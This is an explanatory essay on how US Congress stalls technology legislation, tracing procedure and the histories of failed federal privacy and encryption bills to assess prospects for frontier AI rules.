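# What the history of stalled US technology legislation predicts for frontier AI rules

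## How can a technology bill stop in Congress?

The United States Congress makes federal law through two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Since the mid-1990s, its members have introduced bills on online privacy, encryption, the legal liability of websites and children's use of social media. Many had sponsors in both parties, but few became law. Congress now also has bills before it on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether they pass will depend partly on their subject and partly on a procedure that stops most bills on any subject.

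A bill becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Along the way, it has to get past a long series of people, several of whom can stop it by doing nothing.

### From introduction to signature

If a House member introduced a bill requiring frontier AI developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, the Speaker, who leads the House, would refer it to every committee with authority over some part of it. One committee takes the lead and the others may work only on their own portions, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, a guide by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. An AI testing bill could easily fall under Energy and Commerce (consumer protection), Science (technical standards) and Judiciary (lawsuits). Each committee's chair has other priorities, and the bill can stall while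 the chairs disagree about it. The Senate normally refers a bill only to the committee responsible for its main subject.

A committee's chair decides which bills it takes up, and there are too many to take up them all. In June 2026, the page *US Congress Legislature* from the bill-tracking service LegiScan listed 1,477 bills under House Energy and Commerce alone. If the chair chooses the testing bill, the committee may hold a hearing and will then hold a markup, the session where members amend the bill and vote on it. If a majority votes for the bill, it goes to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote.

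A bill next goes to the floor, which party leaders mostly control. In the House, the majority's leaders choose which bills come up. For a contested bill, they ask the Rules Committee, where the majority has nine seats to the minority's four, for a "special rule" that sets the time for debate and the amendments members may offer. The House must adopt that rule before it can take up the bill. A party with a thin majority can fail even at this step. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* that House Republican leaders cancelled a procedural vote on two of their party's bills that November because 14 of their members were absent.

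Party leaders have gained more control over the agenda at the expense of committees. The political scientists Volden and Wiseman (2025) found in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* that the average House committee chair in 2023–24 sponsored about one bill that became law, the lowest figure in records going back to 1973. They trace the decline to mid-1990s reforms that moved power to the majority party's leadership. A committee chair's support therefore helps a technology bill less than it once did.

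The Senate gives individual members more power to delay a bill than the House does. The majority leader can ask for unanimous consent to take up a bill, but one objection defeats the request. A senator who tells the leader in advance that they will object has placed a "hold" on the bill. Without consent, the Senate must debate and vote on whether to take up the bill. Most Senate debate has no time limit, which makes the filibuster possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (2017) defines filibustering broadly as any use of delaying or obstructive tactics to prevent a vote on a measure.

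The Senate can end debate on a bill through a process called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of the Senate agree (normally 60 senators), at most 30 more hours of consideration follow. Final passage then takes only a simple majority. But the Senate may have to go through cloture once to take up the bill and again to finish it, so even a bill with 60 supporters can use up days of floor time. Leaders have little floor time to spare, so opponents who cannot defeat a bill can still deter leaders from bringing it up by making it take too long.

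The 60-vote threshold may change. According to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026), President Donald Trump wants Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster for legislation so they can pass a voter ID bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and take over in January. Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) reported divisions among them over reform. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counts five approaches under discussion and adds that Trump's veto could make even the most sweeping ineffective until 2029. But a lower threshold would matter immediately for any bill the president was willing to sign.

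The second chamber usually accepts the first one's text. If the two chambers pass different versions of the testing bill, they either send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group of members from each chamber that negotiates a single text. Both chambers must then approve the result without changing it, and the Senate may need cloture for that vote too.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The Congressional Research Service notes that because overrides are rare, Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process. If the president does nothing, the bill normally becomes law, but it may not if Congress has adjourned by then, so a president can sometimes kill a late bill by leaving it unsigned.

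A bill can also fail because Congress runs out of time. A Congress lasts two years, and a bill can become law only in the Congress in which it was introduced. Any bill still pending when the current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and they will face new committee chairs if the majority changes. Much legislation is therefore left to the lame duck session, the weeks between a November election and the new Congress. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quotes a Politico report that members came back on November 30 with less than three weeks of scheduled work left and a December 11 deadline to avoid a government shutdown. The annual defense bill and a farm bill were also still pending. A technology bill with no deadline of its own has to compete with this legislation for time.

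### Two ways round the obstacles

The House can pass a bill quickly under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and needs no special rule. A bill can come up this way even if no committee has reported it, but to pass it needs two-thirds of those voting, or 290 votes if every member takes part. This is the ordinary route for bills with wide support. In 2023–24 the House used it for 681 of the 1,032 measures it considered and spent an average of about 12 minutes on each of the 681, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025).

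Suspension does not help a bill in the Senate, however. Of the 545 House bills that began on this route in those two years, the House passed 536 under suspension and the Senate passed 172, or 32%. On these numbers, a lopsided House vote is weak evidence that a bill will become law.

Another fast procedure, budget reconciliation, does get around the filibuster. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with reconciling House and Senate texts. *After losing Congress, will Republicans finally manage to pass their agenda?* (Meyer and Dillard, 2026) describes it as a special process open only to legislation that complies with complicated Senate budget rules. It suits taxes and spending, but a requirement to test AI models would be hard to fit into it.

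The more promising workaround is to attach the bill to a must-pass bill, which Congress treats as unavoidable, such as the annual defense or spending bill. Senate rules usually allow amendments on unrelated subjects. House rules do not, but the House can waive that restriction with a special rule. The attached text then needs no separate floor vote, and a president who dislikes it can block it only by vetoing the whole package.

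Political scientists have measured how often bills become law inside other bills by searching enacted laws for their text. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call such bills "hitchhikers" and find that more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* finds a similar pattern for Congress as a whole over 30 years, with large differences between policy areas. One striking example is Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who introduced 59 bills in 2023–24. None became law under its own name, but Volden and Wiseman traced substantial parts of 11 of them into other laws, including six into a single defense bill.

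The people who assemble a legislative package decide what goes in, mostly out of public view, and they can remove measures late in the process. In December 2024, congressional leaders shortened a stopgap spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages and dropped some of the measures attached to it, as Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) describes.

### How many bills become law

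Congress completes about one or two of every hundred measures introduced. LegiScan puts the share at 2.1% in 2019–20, 2.0% in 2021–22 and 1.4% in 2023–24. These totals include resolutions that cannot become law, so the share for bills alone is somewhat higher. For the current Congress, USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* gives 149 laws from 17,500 bills as of December 2, 2026, or almost 0.9%, with a few weeks left. About 87% of the bills had never left committee.

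The falling percentage exaggerates the change, because most of the drop comes from extra introductions. Members introduced 10,964 measures in 2009–10 and 19,315 in 2023–24, while the number completed fell only from 311 to 275. Many of the extra measures were never likely to advance. Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona, for example, introduced 521 funding bills on a single day in March 2023, and none advanced. Output is nevertheless low now. In *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, DeSilver (2026) counted 121 laws by mid-October, the second fewest at that point in any Congress of the past four decades. Such totals also include ceremonial laws, such as those that rename federal buildings.

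The fate of bills that have already passed one chamber is a fairer yardstick for a bill with serious backing. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed the House bills that reached the Senate in the three Congresses from 2017 to early 2023, more than 700 in each. In each Congress, 28% became law on their own and another 7% to 12% became law inside other bills, for a total of 35% to 40%. More than half got no action from a Senate committee, and only 2% to 5% died on the Senate floor.

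That last figure probably understates how much the filibuster matters. Leaders seldom spend days on a bill they know is short of 60 votes, so many bills that a filibuster would have stopped must appear in the statistics as deaths in committee.

These numbers do not show that Congress passes too few bills. Volden and Wiseman say that whether too many bills die on the Senate floor depends on how much scrutiny one thinks a policy change needs. In a column that RealClearPolitics featured as *The Senate Filibuster Hangs By a Thread* (2026), Rich Lowry defends the filibuster because it forces compromise and stops temporary majorities from making momentous changes. People disagree about technology bills in the same way. Many cryptographers, for example, think the country was lucky that Congress never required companies to build in police access to encrypted messages. Why a bill stalled is a separate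 question from whether it deserved to pass.

### Terms that recur in technology bills

A few legal terms come up in nearly every fight over a technology bill, and the imaginary testing bill can illustrate most of them.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It can take the form of a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a federal ceiling, which forbids stricter rules. If a federal bill required a yearly safety report, a state could still require quarterly reports under a floor but not under a ceiling.

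A private right of action lets individuals, as well as officials, sue to enforce a law. If the bill included one, a person harmed by an untested model could sue its developer instead of having to rely on a government agency to act.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. It might require a social media company to stop recommending self-harm videos to children, though the law would not specify how.

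Bills usually define frontier AI by the computing power used in training or by the developer's size. For example, a bill might cover any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

### Seven questions for comparing bills

Congress rarely votes a bill down. USAFacts counts only 71 formal rejections among the current Congress's 17,500 bills. For most failures, then, no roll call shows who was responsible, and the causes have to come from comparing bills that stalled with bills that passed. Seven questions make the comparison easier:

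1. Is the bill's scope one harm or general conduct? A ban on one kind of image is narrow, while rules for everything a company does with personal data are broad.
2. Do both parties want the same change? They may both be angry at the same companies and want opposite remedies.
3. Are state law and enforcement settled? This covers the choice between floor and ceiling, and whether individuals can sue.
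4. Is industry united against the bill, or do some companies want it?
5. Do chamber leaders, committee chairs and the president back it? Cosponsors help, but they do not control the agenda.
6. Does it have a vehicle or a deadline? A vehicle is a must-pass bill that can carry it, and a deadline might be the date on which an existing law expires.
7. Did an event trigger it, such as a scandal, an attack or a court ruling?

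The answers to these questions can affect one another. Leaders who want a bill can often attach it to another bill that is moving, and a shocking event can lead both parties to support the same remedy, so seven favorable answers don't count as seven independent points in a bill's favor.

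## Why is there no general federal privacy law?

US federal privacy laws apply to particular industries and kinds of records. Hospitals, banks and video rental businesses each have a statute to follow, but no federal law sets rules for personal data in general. Committee leaders from both parties have tried to write one, and in 2022 a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor.

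### The laws for single industries

The video rental law has the simplest origin. In 1987, while the Senate was considering Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, a Washington newspaper printed a list of films that Bork's household had rented. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the following year. It generally requires rental businesses to get a customer's consent before revealing what that customer watched. Customers can sue for at least $2,500, and states can set stricter rules.

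A lawsuit prompted the financial privacy rules, and Congress passed them as part of a larger banking bill. In 1999 Congress was rewriting banking law to let banks, insurers and securities firms merge, which those industries badly wanted. That June, Minnesota's attorney general sued U.S. Bank for selling customers' account information to a telemarketer. The final law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, requires financial firms to tell customers how they share data and to let them refuse some sharing with outside companies.

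The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) was mainly meant to help workers keep insurance between jobs, but it also pushed insurers and hospitals toward electronic billing. Congress gave itself three years to decide who could see the electronic records. It failed to agree, so under a fallback in the act, the Department of Health and Human Services wrote the health privacy rules instead.

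HIPAA and the financial law both set minimum standards that states can exceed. Sixteen state attorneys general give an example in *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders. HIPAA binds insurers and health care providers, so an app that stores a user's diabetes diagnosis may not be covered. In 2013 California extended its own medical privacy law to such software.

A general privacy law would be harder to write than a narrow one. It would have to cover shoe shops, dating apps, data brokers (companies that collect and resell personal information) and the advertising businesses that pay for much of the internet. Each has its own reasons to seek an exemption. Congress can still pass narrow limits, such as a 2024 ban on data brokers selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries. For most other commercial uses of data, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main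 federal consumer protection agency, relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices.

### The trade between state law and lawsuits

General privacy bills have stalled mainly because of disputes over whether federal law should preempt state law and whether individuals should be able to sue. *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal* (2026), published by ITIF, a think tank that favors a single national standard, names both disputes as the main causes.

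Business groups want a federal privacy law that states cannot exceed and that individuals cannot sue under. In *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, that companies selling nationwide have to track every state's rules. An estimate prepared for California's own regulator found that the state's latest rules alone will cost businesses at least $4.8 billion over ten years. Crenshaw also points to more than 4,000 claims under state wiretap laws, which legislators wrote to stop telephone eavesdropping and lawyers now use against websites for ordinary tracking tools such as cookies.

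Privacy groups want a federal law that sets a minimum standard, lets states pass stricter rules, and gives individuals the right to sue violators. They argue that technology changes faster than Congress amends its laws, so barring stricter state laws would keep the rules from being updated. They want private suits because regulators have limited staff and may lose interest in enforcement under a new administration.

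These positions leave room for a trade in which businesses could get one national standard in place of the state laws and consumers could get the right to enforce it themselves in court. The two bills that came closest to passing both contained a version of this deal.

### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022)

In June 2022, Frank Pallone of New Jersey and Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the top Democrat and top Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft privacy bill with Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would have let companies collect only the data they needed to provide what a customer had asked for, or to serve one of a list of approved purposes, such as preventing fraud. Lawyers call this data minimization. A recipe app could not have recorded which other apps were on a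 phone just because its privacy policy mentioned this.

The bill was a compromise on both disputes. It would have displaced state laws on the subjects it covered, with a long list of exceptions, including Illinois' law on fingerprints and face scans and the states' general consumer protection laws. Individuals could have sued, but only from two years after the law took effect. They would first have had to notify the FTC and their state's attorney general and give them 60 days to decide whether to take the case. Successful plaintiffs could have recovered their actual losses and legal fees, but not the fixed sum per violation that makes large class actions lucrative. Small companies would have been exempt from these suits.

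The committee approved the bill that July by a vote of 53 to 2, according to *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. Two California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, voted no.

California already had a general privacy law, which the state legislature passed in 2018 and voters strengthened in 2020. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's new privacy agency objected that the federal bill would weaken the state law and stop California from improving it. The committee had tried to compromise by letting the California agency enforce the federal law. On September 1, Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, sided with the state's leaders. She praised the committee's work but said the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had.

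The main obstacle in the Senate was Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee. She thought the House bill's enforcement was too weak, and she wanted people to be able to sue sooner. She also wanted tighter limits on contracts that send disputes to private arbitration instead of court. She had her own draft and did not take up the House bill.

Pelosi controlled the House floor and Cantwell controlled the Senate committee, so their objections outweighed the 53 votes. Pelosi's objection concerned state law and Cantwell's concerned lawsuits, and a concession to either could have lost Republican support. Exempting California would have preserved much of the patchwork of state laws that businesses wanted to end, and making it easier to sue would have exposed them to the litigation they feared.

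### The American Privacy Rights Act (2024)

By 2024 McMorris Rodgers chaired House Energy and Commerce, and that April she and Cantwell announced a joint bill. It seemed to remove the main obstacle of 2022, since the chairs of both responsible committees now supported the same text. Cantwell had won stronger limits on arbitration and a private right of action without the two-year delay, while McMorris Rodgers had won a national standard to replace most state privacy laws.

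Few others liked the new terms. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) describes the bill's preemption as very broad. Crenshaw, for the Chamber, calls the same provision too weak because it displaced only state laws "covered by" the federal one. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, said he could not support a privacy bill that empowered trial lawyers. House Republican leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, also disliked that the bill allowed private lawsuits.

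In June, to win over Republicans, the sponsors released a new draft that dropped requirements to assess algorithms for harm and provisions against discriminatory uses of data. Civil rights groups turned against the bill, and Republican leaders still opposed it. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee's June 27 markup minutes before it was due to start. She retired at the end of that Congress, and Cantwell lost her committee chair when Republicans took the Senate.

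### The SECURE Data Act (2026)

House Republicans then wrote a bill without Democrats. Energy and Commerce chair Brett Guthrie of Kentucky set up a working group in February 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* lists its size as nine members. The group's leader, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026 with ten Republican cosponsors.

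The U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Data Act* (2026) would let people see, correct, delete and download the data a company holds about them. They could also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and important decisions that a computer makes about them with no human involved. Companies would need consent before using sensitive data, and data brokers would have to join a national registry.

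The data minimization rule is looser than the one in the 2022 bill. Companies could collect what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for whatever purposes they disclose. The recipe app could therefore list advertising as a purpose in its privacy notice and collect the data it reasonably needed for advertising, unless the data was sensitive. The user's protection would be the right to opt out afterward.

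The sponsors gave business what it wanted on both of the old disputes. The bill contains no private right of action and would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026, *SECURE Data Act*). Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it. The attorneys general add in their letter that companies would have 45 days to correct any violation before facing a penalty, that this provision has no end date, and that states could not collect civil penalties.

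Using "relates to" instead of "covered by" could determine whether federal law overrides many state laws. The Supreme Court has read "covering" narrowly, so that a state rule is overridden only if federal rules substantially deal with the same subject. It has called "related to" deliberately expansive. Twelve states, for example, require companies to honor a browser signal that opts a person out of data sales on every site at once. The SECURE Data Act would only order a three-year study of such signals. A state could argue that the federal law did not "cover" them, but it would struggle to argue that its rule did not "relate to" a federal right to opt out. The attorneys general fear that the wording could also override breach notification laws and laws that hide judges' home addresses.

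A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Republicans praised the certainty it would give businesses, and subcommittee chair Gus Bilirakis of Florida said Americans' protection depends on which state they live in. Pallone replied that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and would take away Californians' ability to delete their data from every broker in one step. Two Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida said companies should have to ask before sharing people's data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon questioned what consent means when people, himself included, click "yes" without reading.

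Witnesses disagreed about how the bill compares with state law. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) quotes Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, who called the model "proven," and Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC, who called the proposed standard "weaker than the weakest state law." The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* offers a more useful comparison, placing the bill closest to the narrower state laws, such as those of Kentucky, Iowa and Utah. On that reading, the bill would give new rights to people in states with no general law, change little for Kentuckians, and take rights away from Californians.

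LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees, and all 11 sponsors are Republicans. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a general privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small." The November elections further reduced the Republican version's chances. Bracy reported in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (2026) that Pallone is in line to chair Energy and Commerce in January. Rijo, in *Democrats win Congress* (2026), concludes that the result closes the Republican route to preemption for at least two years, though the Senate's 60-vote threshold and President Trump's veto will also stop Democrats from passing a law alone. EPIC expects a wave of new privacy bills and hearings in the next Congress,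 according to Newsroom America's *EPIC Vows to Be "Your Voice in the Room"* (2026).

### How state laws made the bargain harder

Five states had passed general privacy laws when the House committee approved the 2022 bill. By the June 2026 hearing, there were 22. Each new state law gives companies another set of rules to follow, and so a stronger reason to want a federal law that bars stricter state rules. It also gives that state's members of Congress a reason to oppose such a law. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some past bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states opposed the preemption of their laws.

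A state law can also create an agency with its own reasons to resist federal preemption. California's voters set up a privacy agency in 2020, and it is now one of the most active opponents of preemption. Bloomberg Government's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* reports that the agency has brought more than a dozen enforcement actions, including one against Ford, and that its director traveled to Washington to lobby. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a letter to the House committee, warns that the bill would end the state's one-step deletion tool, which more than 280,000 people used in its first few months. The law was still fairly new when Newsom and Pelosi defended it in 2022, but if the bill passed now, California's members of Congress would have to explain to constituents why they were losing a service they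 already use.

Failed federal bills have even added to the state laws that later bills would displace. According to EPIC, Maryland's legislators based their data minimization rule on language from Pallone's failed 2022 bill. When Pallone complained about Maryland at the 2026 hearing, he was therefore partly defending a state law that drew on his own bill.

This explanation has limits, because most state laws follow a similar template and those states would lose little under a federal law at the same level. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, counts 20 states with a "consensus" approach that 1,119 Democratic and 1,449 Republican state legislators supported. That count somewhat weakens the Chamber's complaint about a patchwork, since companies should find it fairly easy to follow 20 similar laws. The burden presumably comes mostly from the states that went further, such as California and Maryland,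 which also have the most to lose from such a federal law.

The signatures on the attorneys general's letter against the bill also suggest that party matters at least as much as having a state law. The California agency's April 2026 letter lists 21 states with general privacy laws, including California. Only nine of those states' attorneys general signed the letter against the bill, and ten of the twelve who did not sign were Republicans. Seven signatures came from states not on the list. Some of those states have narrower laws at stake, such as Illinois' law on face scans and Washington's on health data. But all the signers except New Hampshire's were Democrats.

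### A privacy bill without a preemption dispute

The Email Privacy Act is a useful test of whether preemption alone explains why federal privacy bills stall, because it left state law alone. A 1986 statute allowed investigators to demand emails more than 180 days old from a provider without a warrant. The 180-day cutoff made some sense when storage was expensive and people downloaded their messages, but very little once they kept years of mail online. The bill would have required a warrant for messages of any age. Large technology companies supported it, and the House passed it 419 to 0 under suspension of the rules in April 2016.

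The Email Privacy Act stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2016. Some civil agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, had long objected that they investigate fraud but cannot obtain criminal warrants. Senator John Cornyn of Texas proposed an amendment to let the FBI obtain records of people's internet use without a judge's approval, and Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama proposed one to make providers hand over data in emergencies. The Senate sponsors, Republican Mike Lee of Utah and Democrat Patrick Leahy of Vermont, thought these changes would turn a privacy bill into a surveillance bill, so they withdrew it from the committee's agenda in June. The House passed the bill again in 2017 and added it to its version of the annual defense bill in 2018, but the final defense bill left it out.

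A privacy bill can fail even without a dispute over preemption, new private lawsuits against companies or united industry opposition. A few senators with a competing goal were enough to stop the Email Privacy Act. The Act is an imperfect comparison for a general privacy bill, because it restricted the government and its opponents were investigators, while a general bill restricts companies and meets different opponents. Email privacy was also less urgent than the House vote might suggest. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and the large providers had begun to insist on one everywhere. Supporters already had most of what they wanted in practice, so it was easier for them to give up the bill than to accept the amendments.

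### Answers to the seven questions

None of the three general bills had a deadline, was attached to a must-pass bill, or closely followed a shock like the Bork story. The closest equivalent was the news in March 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Congress held hearings, and California passed its privacy law that June.

| Question | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | SECURE Data Act (2026) | Email Privacy Act (2016) |
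|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General | General | General, except financial and some other data | One change to warrant rules |
| Do both parties want the same change? | Largely, in the House committee | The two sponsors did, but support fell away on both sides | No | Yes in the House; senators split over surveillance |
| Are state law and enforcement settled? | Compromise on both, which California's leaders and Cantwell rejected | Compromise on both, which Republican leaders rejected | No: a ceiling and no private suits, over Democratic objections | Not in dispute |
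| Industry position | Divided, with strong objections to private suits | Divided, with objections to private suits and weak preemption | Major business groups in favor | Technology companies in favor |
| Leadership | House committee leaders for; Speaker and Senate committee chair against | Both committee chairs for; House majority leaders against | House committee chair for; his likely successor against | House leaders for; no agreement in the Senate committee |
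| Vehicle or deadline | None | None | None | None in 2016; dropped from the defense bill in 2018 |
| Triggering event | None recent | None recent | None recent | None recent |

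## Why has Congress not settled the encryption dispute?

The Email Privacy Act covered messages that a provider could read and hand over. Congress has argued for even longer about messages encrypted so that the provider cannot read them. Police and prosecutors want a law that guarantees them access with a warrant, while technology companies and most security researchers want a law that bars the government from demanding access. Each side has backed bills since the 1990s, but neither has gotten the law it wants.

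An email provider typically encrypts messages but keeps a key, so it can read them if a court orders it to. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages. To give police access, the company would have to keep a spare key or build some other way in, which a thief could also use. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) notes that researchers have yet to show how to build access that works only in lawful circumstances. A 2024 breach of American phone companies shows the danger. Hackers working for China reached the systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

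### The Clipper chip and the wiretap law

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a microchip that would encrypt phone calls strongly but let the government decrypt them. Each chip would have its own key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would split a copy of the key between the Commerce Department's standards institute and the Treasury, and release both halves to investigators who had legal authority for a wiretap. Each call would also carry data identifying its chip, so that investigators would know which key they needed.

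Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, but the government planned to order so many that the chip would become the standard. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that the government's own standards institute received 320 public comments, two of them favorable. Apple, IBM and other large companies objected, and Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to.

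In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to defeat the Clipper chip's access feature. The receiving phone checked the packet intended to give police access with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try made-up packets until one passed, and the call would go through with strong encryption and a packet useless to the police. Clipper did not recover, and Congress never had to vote on it.

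Congress did pass a surveillance law that year, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Phone companies were switching to digital networks, and the FBI feared that its wiretaps would stop working. CALEA requires phone companies to keep their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. In return, according to Kehl and colleagues, law enforcement had to accept that the law would leave encryption alone. A phone company must decrypt a customer's call only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Congress also strengthened the privacy of electronic records and authorized $500 million to help pay for network upgrades. Both chambers passed the bill without a recorded vote.

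CALEA's carve-out became more important once people moved from phone calls to messaging apps. The law does not cover "information services," a category that includes most apps, and even a phone company cannot decrypt communications if it does not keep the keys.

### The fight over exports

The government had more power over exported encryption. Until 1996 it classed encryption products as munitions, and companies generally could not export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Many companies sold the same weak product at home to avoid making two versions. The limits were hard to enforce because software can cross a border over the internet, unlike the AI chips that later export controls cover.

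After Clipper failed, the administration tried to use the export rules to save key escrow. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building products with a recovery key. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on the idea.

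In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin describe a "strike-counter-strike pattern" in which most bills in Congress would have either regulated encryption heavily or removed nearly all the rules. Representative Bob Goodlatte of Virginia introduced the most popular one, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have freed encryption exports and barred the government from requiring key escrow. A majority of House members cosponsored it.

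Five House committees worked on the SAFE Act in 1997. Three kept its main provisions, but the National Security Committee tightened the export controls, and the Intelligence Committee rewrote the bill to require police access to encryption sold in the United States. Gerald Solomon, who chaired the Rules Committee, sided with the FBI and kept the bill off the floor. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee passed over a similar export bill and approved one that promoted recovery keys, but that bill also failed.

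The executive branch settled the export question on its own. It loosened the rules in stages and dropped the demand for recovery keys. In September 1999, the White House announced the end of nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption. An earlier study that Jarvis and Martin discuss credits Congress with some of this, on the theory that the White House expected the SAFE Act to pass. The disagreement among the House committees makes that doubtful, though the White House must have seen from the number of cosponsors that it would struggle to pass a law of its own.

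### The San Bernardino iPhone

The dispute returned in 2014, when Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off the phone's limits on guessing the passcode, and Apple refused. The day before the March 2016 hearing, the Justice Department said that an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. The department soon gained access and dropped the case, so the courts never decided whether the government could compel Apple to help.

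Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the top Republican and top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a draft bill in April 2016. It would have required a company that received a court order for data to provide it in readable form or help investigators obtain it in that form. The draft stated that it gave the government no power to dictate how companies design their products, but a company could not have obeyed such an order if it had encrypted the messages so that even it could not read them. President Barack Obama declined to support the bill, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon promised to filibuster it, and the sponsors never formally introduced it.

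Opponents of encryption backdoors also failed to change the law. In February 2016, House members from both parties planned a bill to stop states from requiring weakened encryption, as Fortune's *House Bill Will Aim to Prohibit Laws Requiring Encryption Backdoors* (2016) reported, but it did not pass. Opinion in the House also shifted with events. Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) describes an overwhelming House vote in June 2015 to deny funds for any attempt to require backdoors. A year later, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, the House rejected a similar amendment by 222 votes to 198.

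### From mandates to lawsuits

Three Republican senators tried a direct mandate again in June 2020. Their Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act aimed to end what they called "warrant-proof" encryption, according to ITPro's *Senators propose a bill aimed at ending warrant-proof encryption*. One of them, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, chaired the Judiciary Committee, but even his committee did not vote on it.

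Graham had more success with a bill that barely mentioned encryption. In March 2020, he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the EARN IT Act, which targeted child sexual abuse material. A commission would have written rules for fighting abuse. In cases about such material, a company that ignored the rules could have lost the protection of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what users post. Critics expected the commission to call for scanning messages, which a service with end-to-end encryption cannot do on its own servers.

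The Judiciary Committee approved the EARN IT Act unanimously that July, after the sponsors made the commission's rules voluntary and Leahy added protection for encryption. The new version instead let victims and states bring more claims under state law. In NetChoice's *Senate panel advances bill targeting online child sexual abuse*, the trade group's lawyer, Carl Szabo, called this "an even stealthier move to mandate backdoors" because state laws could now have that effect. The committee approved later versions in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 text weakened the protection by letting courts consider a company's use of encryption as evidence. The full Senate never voted on any version.

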